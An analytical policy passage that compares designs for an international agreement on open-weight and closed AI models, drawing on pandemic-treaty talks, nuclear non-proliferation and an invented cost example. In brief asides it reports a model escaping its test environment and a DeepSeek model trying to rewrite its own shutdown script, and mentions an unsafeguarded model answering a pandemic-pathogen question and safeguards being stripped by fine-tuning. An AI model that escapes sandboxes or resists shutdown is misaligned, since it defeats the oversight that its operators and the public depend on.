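The negotiators also disagree about how much to settle in advance. One option is to put full standard contracts in the annex, so that every company knows the terms. The other is to set only minimum requirements and let WHO bargain with each manufacturer later. More than 80 countries, mostly from the Africa Group and an allied group of developing states, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, found that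 nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round called for contracts.

That round ended without consensus, although delegates told Ramakrishnan that positions were moving closer (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says its members still aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

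Data is the hardest part of the bargain because, like model weights, it is hard to control once it is public. A laboratory can refuse to hand over a virus sample until a company signs a contract, but if the virus's sequence is in an open database, the company may be able to make a vaccine without asking for a sample. Any rule that relies on controlling access therefore has to apply before the data becomes public.

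Some scientists use a middle way between open and closed sharing. GISAID, the database that holds most of the world's flu and COVID-19 sequences, is free, but users have to identify themselves, credit the people who supplied the data and agree not to pass it to outsiders. These terms reassured countries that had been reluctant to share, and they uploaded millions of sequences during the pandemic. Gated downloads of model weights work in much the same way, but a leak is more serious. One user who breaks GISAID's rules does limited harm, because the rules are mainly meant to ensure fair credit.

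The United States is outside both systems because it never ratified the biodiversity convention and left WHO in January 2026. Drug companies based there can still sign contracts with WHO, which is one advantage of dealing with companies directly. An AI agreement could similarly seek contracts with developers whose governments refuse to join, but it would have to offer something those developers wanted, such as access to its members' markets.

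### Restraint in return for access

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help each other develop it. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

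Middle powers want assured access to closed models if they are to give up future open weights, so an exchange like this would appeal to them, but it would not be neutral. The nuclear treaty openly divides its members into two classes with different rights, and the unarmed countries have complained for decades that the armed ones still have their weapons. An AI treaty built the same way would let a few countries keep the most powerful weights and leave everyone else dependent on their goodwill.

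The access would also be less secure. A country that loses its supplier of reactor fuel can usually keep its reactors running for months on the fuel it already has, and it can store more as a precaution. API access can't be stored, as Anthropic's customers found in June, so a country that lost it would have no reserve to use.

In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had built nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had strategic reasons, but the decision gave India much of what the treaty's members had received in return for forgoing weapons. Countries would have little reason to join an AI agreement if outsiders could keep publishing powerful weights and still buy access to the best closed models.

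The nuclear comparison fails most clearly when it comes to inspection. Making bomb material takes large plants and scarce uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. If a country secretly gives some away, inspectors may notice the shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who found the file there would still have to check who had been able to copy it.

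## Ways to write one rulebook, compared

Most proposals for governing open-weight and closed models together follow one of five designs. An agreement could give all developers identical duties. It could ask less of open-weight developers. It could give each kind of developer different duties that leave the public facing the same risk. It could let developers publish the weights only of models up to a set level of ability, perhaps with a waiting period for models above it. Or it could regulate how people use models and the chips that run them, without restricting publication. Most of these proposals are meant for one company or one country, so negotiators would have to adapt them for a treaty.

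### An invented case

Suppose an agreement's members are worried about models that can break into company networks. They decide that a model is dangerous if, with its safeguards off, it completes a simulated attack at least five times in ten. Two laboratories then finish models that each succeed six times in ten. One laboratory plans to sell access to its model, and the other plans to publish the weights.

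Without safeguards, each model would add $100 million a year to the damage attackers already do. The closed developer spends $10 million a year watching its customers and closing accounts, which prevents 80 per cent of that damage and leaves $20 million. The open-weight developer can't remove the hacking ability without making the model a poor programmer, so publishing it would leave the full $100 million. Testing costs either developer $2 million. (All these figures are invented.)

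The figures are calculated as if each model were the only one released. When both are available, someone banned from the closed model could download the open-weight one, so publishing the weights would also make the closed developer's monitoring less useful.

### The same duties for everyone

MacCarthy makes the fullest case for identical duties. He wants developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights, and he wants governments to ban models that fail their assessments. He sees publication as a separate business decision. Open-weight models can also misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Cybersecurity researchers say that Kimi K3, for example, escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

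In the invented case, the common test is too lenient for the open-weight model if regulators leave the safeguards on, and too strict for the closed model if they switch them off. With the safeguards on, both models refuse to attack and both pass. Each developer pays $2 million for the test, and the closed model then causes $20 million of damage a year while the open-weight one causes $100 million. With the safeguards off, both models fail and neither causes any damage, but the public loses a closed model whose developer could have stopped most of the misuse.

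Safeguards can greatly change test results. In a Concordia AI evaluation described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

Critics of common duties say it is pointless to require safeguards that anyone can remove. MacCarthy himself describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out. This is a good argument for requiring safeguards on both kinds of model. It doesn't show that the same safeguards protect the public equally well on both, and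 in the invented case they don't.

Regulators could avoid the problem by testing the most dangerous version of each model that an outsider could obtain. The wording would still be the same for everyone, but the two developers would no longer get the same result. The rule would then work much like one that limits remaining risk.

### Lighter duties for open models

The EU excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, and the American review reportedly excludes open models. If an agreement excused open-weight developers from testing, the closed developer in the invented case would spend $12 million in the first year and leave $20 million in damage. The open-weight developer might spend $100,000 on documents, publish the weights and leave $100 million in damage. A closed developer could also escape most of its duties by publishing its weights, so the exemption would encourage developers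 to do something that nobody can reverse.

The usual answer is to limit the relief to weaker models, as the EU does. Lighter duties then help small developers with little risk to the public. But neither model in the invented case would qualify, so the agreement would still need another rule for dangerous models.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes a different kind of *safe harbour*, or legal protection from liability. It would protect the leading American laboratories, most of which sell closed models. They have asked Congress for an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In return, any laboratory that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule,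 once they had passed independent risk evaluations.

The exemption would help the laboratories because, according to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. The public would get a steady supply of American open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute thinks this would let developers plan around future releases, which they can't do now.

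The closed developer in the invented case probably couldn't publish its new model under this scheme, because the model would fail the evaluation. It would have to publish a weaker model instead, and might lose some sales to that model. The open-weight developer would have no new duties unless it also wanted the exemption. The scheme would increase the supply of open-weight models without doing anything about the dangerous one.

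*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring the leading laboratories to publish small models related to their main ones, but not the main models themselves. It presents this as a way to increase both safety and innovation.

A promised schedule could pressure evaluators to pass a model on time, though the Manhattan Institute's condition that models pass first gives evaluators grounds to refuse. Turning the scheme into a treaty would be harder, because only the United States can grant relief from American antitrust law, and a Chinese laboratory that already publishes its weights has little use for such relief. An international version would have to offer something else, such as easier access to members' markets.

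### Different duties, same remaining risk

An agreement could instead limit the harm that remains after each developer has done what it can to reduce it. Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight releases comes close to this, because it treats a model as too dangerous at a lower level of ability if the developer plans to publish the weights. A model safety framework from the testing organisation METR (2025) contains a procedure that could suit developers of both open-weight and closed models. The developer compares its assessment with a set of risk tiers, then judges whether its safeguards are effective enough for the risk it has measured.

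Suppose the agreement allowed each model to add at most $25 million of damage a year. The closed developer would comply because its model adds $20 million. The open-weight developer would have to keep its weights private, but it could sell access and monitor customers as the closed developer does. That would also limit its model's damage to $20 million, and would cost $12 million in the first year, not counting the computers needed to serve customers. It could publish the weights if defenders improved their systems enough to cut the damage from an unprotected model by three-quarters, or if someone invented a safeguard that survived retraining.

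A careless closed developer could also exceed the limit. If its monitoring prevented only half of the damage, $50 million of it would remain, and the developer would have to improve its controls or stop selling the model.

The main difficulty is that nobody can measure the remaining damage with any confidence. One competent evaluator might estimate $15 million for a model and another $60 million, and the developer would prefer the lower figure. Regulators could use a rougher measure, such as the time and money a skilled tester needs to get a working attack from each model in its publicly available form. If this took an hour for the open-weight model and three weeks for the closed one, regulators would have a sound reason to treat the two differently, though they still wouldn't know how many attackers would try.

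Open-weight developers could also object that the limit for hacking would currently amount to a ban on publishing powerful models. But the ban would end when defences caught up.

### Publishing weights up to a set level

Capability tiers are simpler to apply, because regulators only have to measure what a model can do. Özcan and colleagues would let developers open a model in proportion to how safe they have shown it to be. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, under a system similar to the one for accessing UK Biobank health data. Others could experiment with it in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment where they can't access the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

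Two AI models from 2025 show why companies can't each set their own risk threshold. Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. By July, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but there was no common standard for deciding whether it was.

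DeepSeek has since written its own tiers. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. Under the policy, approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights. The company will assign each model a separate level for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological hazards, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

| Level | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
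|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Matches or beats that model, but trails the leading closed ones | An analysis against its "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without the online service's safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Matches or beats the leading closed models | Documented evidence that the model is safely below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

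TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the company compares models area by area rather than by overall score. This is sensible because a model that is mediocre in general could still be the best available at one dangerous task.

Chinese scholars have proposed a national system of tiers. Cheung and Wang describe a plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would publish it only within strict limits.

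Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would cover almost every good programming model, including many that Chinese companies have already published. Neither idea had become law in August, though China's draft export catalogue has since moved partway towards tiers.

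Under a simple tier rule, the closed developer in the invented case could sell access, but the open-weight developer could not publish. If the open-weight developer also sold access, each would spend $12 million and leave $20 million of damage. A limit on remaining risk would give the same result, but a tier rule would not stop a closed developer with poor monitoring.

Tiers also create a sharp cutoff. A developer whose model succeeded four times in ten could publish it, even if it would do nearly as much damage as one that succeeded five times. Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would have about a 17 per cent chance of scoring below five and escaping the rule. With 100 attempts and a line at 50 successes, that chance would fall to about 2 per cent. More attempts cost more money, but the extra cost is fairly small compared with the damage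 in the example.

Whether the line should move is a harder question. DeepSeek's levels depend on what other developers have released, so a model it withholds today could later fall to L1 without changing. That makes sense for marginal risk, because withholding a model achieves little once people can download a better one. But it also lets one reckless developer loosen the rule for everyone else. A fixed line, as in the invented case, would avoid this, but members would need a way to change it.

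### Who would set the level

Özcan and colleagues would ideally use formal international standards, such as those from ISO, but think setting them takes too long for AI. In the meantime, they want government AI safety institutes to develop risk thresholds and testing methods, and to coordinate this work through their international network. They also suggest scientific boards like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews whether advances in chemistry affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, the institutes have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on the most advanced models, while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications.

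DeepSeek will decide for itself which weights to keep private. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, and the company says the teams that test models will be independent of those that release them. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. Outsiders will therefore struggle to check whether its decisions are right. The policy is a useful precedent for a treaty mainly because a leading publisher of open weights has accepted that some weights should stay private.

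The new channel between Washington and Beijing is not ready for this job. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Gilad Abiri also points out in Caixin that reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong.

An agreement could let a technical board propose changes that take effect by a set date unless enough governments object. Governments already update many shipping-safety rules this way. For open weights, a mistaken decision to relax a limit would be permanent, so members might let the board tighten limits through this process but require a vote to relax them. Open-weight developers could fairly complain that this would keep limits in place after they were no longer needed, so the agreement would also need to make the board review each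 limit regularly, perhaps every six months.

### Publishing the weights later

Delayed release is a gentler version of the tiers. Thinking Machines, the American developer of the open-weight Inkling models, proposes it in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company would start with API access for a limited group and then widen it to the public, with monitoring. Customers could next fine-tune the model on the company's computers. The company would publish the weights only when the evidence supported doing so. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it would earn money from the fine-tuning stage.

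The stages give defenders early access to find and repair weaknesses, let vetted researchers study the model's internal workings, and show through monitored public use what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are gone. The company stresses that the process need not end in publication, and that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain useful.

Suppose the open-weight developer in the invented case sells monitored access for six months, and defenders use the time to halve the damage that an unprotected model could do. It then publishes the weights. The first year's damage would be:

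*(½ × $20 million) + (½ × $50 million) = $35 million*

That is about a third of the damage from publishing at once. But from the second year, the published model would cause $50 million in damage a year, twice the limit in the remaining-risk example. The developer would also spend $7 million on testing and monitoring, and its model would be six months old when published. That delay may matter more commercially because open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by several months.

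Inkling doesn't show whether the plan would work for a dangerous model. Thinking Machines tested Inkling internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that complied with harmful requests. The company concluded that publishing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company had much less reason to hold it back.

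The plan's biggest gap is that Thinking Machines hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without these criteria, a cautious regulator could delay publication forever, and a developer in a hurry could treat the stages as a formality. The company admits this and plans to publish more detailed criteria, including conditions for stopping. A treaty would need those criteria before it could rely on the method.

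### Rules on use and chips

Some people would leave release decisions to developers. Stout wants governments to make laboratories more secure, have companies police their APIs and monitor physical infrastructure. He argues mainly that a company providing access to a model can often prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else, because it sees accounts, payments and patterns of requests. He also thinks billions of devices will need AI protection that $200-a-month subscriptions can't provide, and that open-weight models may be the only affordable way to supply it.

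Stout's own example shows how hard it can be to police an API. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic detected the scheme, which supports Stout's view that API owners are well placed to do so, but only after it had grown very large.

In the invented case, neither developer would have to test its model before release. The closed developer would spend $10 million on monitoring, and $20 million of damage would remain. The open-weight developer would publish at no extra cost, and the companies hosting its model would monitor their own customers. If 40 per cent of the damage came through those companies and they prevented 80 per cent of that share, $68 million of damage would remain. Most of it would come from people running the model on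 their own machines, whom no API owner can see.

Gomes would try to reach those machines through the chips. He proposes three starting rules for chips that can prove how someone is using them:

- Training runs above a set size would produce a signed record of the computing used.
- The most powerful models would run only as approved copies on approved hardware.
- Chips would report regularly that they were complying, and lose some of their abilities if they didn't.

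A group of states could set the rules together. Regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, would check compliance, so that richer countries didn't control the whole system.

Gomes says these rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but the rule requiring approval for every copy of a powerful model is hard to reconcile with open weights, because people could no longer download the model and run it as they like. For the model in the invented case, the rule could amount to a hardware-enforced limit on publication.

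Older chips are the other obvious weakness, since they would keep running without these checks. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, in which governments allowed several years of transition but held new production to stricter standards. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an old chip can run any new model that fits on it, while an old refrigerator leaks a limited amount of gas. So the hardware rules might eventually control large data centres quite well, but they would do little about a dangerous open-weight model published next year.

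### The results side by side

The costs below cover the first year of the invented case and leave out the computers needed to serve customers.

| Design | Cost to closed developer | Cost to open-weight developer | Damage left by closed model | Damage left by open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical duties, safeguards on in the test | $12m | $2m | $20m | $100m |
| Identical duties, safeguards off in the test | $2m and all sales | $2m and the release | None | None |
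| Lighter duties for open models, with no upper limit | $12m | $0.1m | $20m | $100m |
| Same remaining risk | $12m | $12m and the open release | $20m | $20m |
| Capability tiers | $12m | $12m and the open release | $20m | $20m |
| Delayed release | $12m | $7m and a six-month wait | $20m | $35m |
| Rules on use and chips, before new chips arrive | $10m | None, but hosts pay | $20m | $68m |

The two designs that keep both models available and leave equal damage do so by stopping the open-weight developer from publishing its weights. Equal spending is therefore a poor measure of equal burden. The developer loses its usual way of reaching users, and if it lacks enough chips, it may be unable to sell access instead.

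The scores in the next table are judgements about each design in general, and those for acceptability are the least certain.

| Design | Neutral in text | Neutral in burden | Neutral in outcome | United States | China | Middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical duties | Yes | For testing, but not for monitoring | No | Doubtful if mandatory | Possible | Possible |
| Lighter duties for open models | No | No | No | Doubtful | Likely | Likely |
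| Same remaining risk | Yes | No | Yes, if measurable | Possible | Doubtful | Only with assured access |
| Capability tiers | No | No | Mostly | Possible | Possible | Only with assured access |
| Delayed release | No | Partly | Partly | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Rules on use and chips | Yes | Partly | No | Likely for APIs, doubtful for chips | Doubtful for chips | Possible |

### What governments could accept

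The United States would probably find any mandatory system difficult now. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the talks between the two governments with President Trump's public rejection of such limits. The US government already exempts open models from its voluntary review, but a treaty with the same exemption would impose costs on American closed developers that most of their Chinese competitors would avoid.

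Stout argues that rules on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in American courts. The main US law on economic sanctions exempts informational materials, and judges relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. This favours API rules over limits on publishing model weights. A chip system that let foreign governments help set rules for American data centres would be much harder to get through Congress.

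China has more room to choose. Webster infers that the government hasn't considered the releases so far an unacceptable risk. He thinks it still hasn't decided how to balance openness against control, and that growing cyber threats to Chinese interests could change its mind. But publishing models brings Beijing influence. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries using Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Beijing would want something in return for giving up that influence.

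China seems more likely to accept tiers than any other limit on publication, since its scholars and now DeepSeek have proposed versions of them. The two governments could still disagree badly about the top tier's purpose. Under Chen's plan, a model might stay private because it is too valuable to share, which would not help foreign hospitals or power companies. A treaty would have to define the top tier by the harm a model could do to the public in any country.

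China would have good reason to distrust controls built into chips that American companies design. Middle powers might trust them slightly more if regional authorities did the checking, as Gomes suggests, but they would still depend on foreign suppliers for the chips.

Middle powers would probably accept delayed release more readily than permanent limits, because they could expect to get the weights eventually. During the wait, they would need access to the closed version and some assurance that the developer's government couldn't cut off that access. The wait would also have to be short enough for the weights to still be useful when released.
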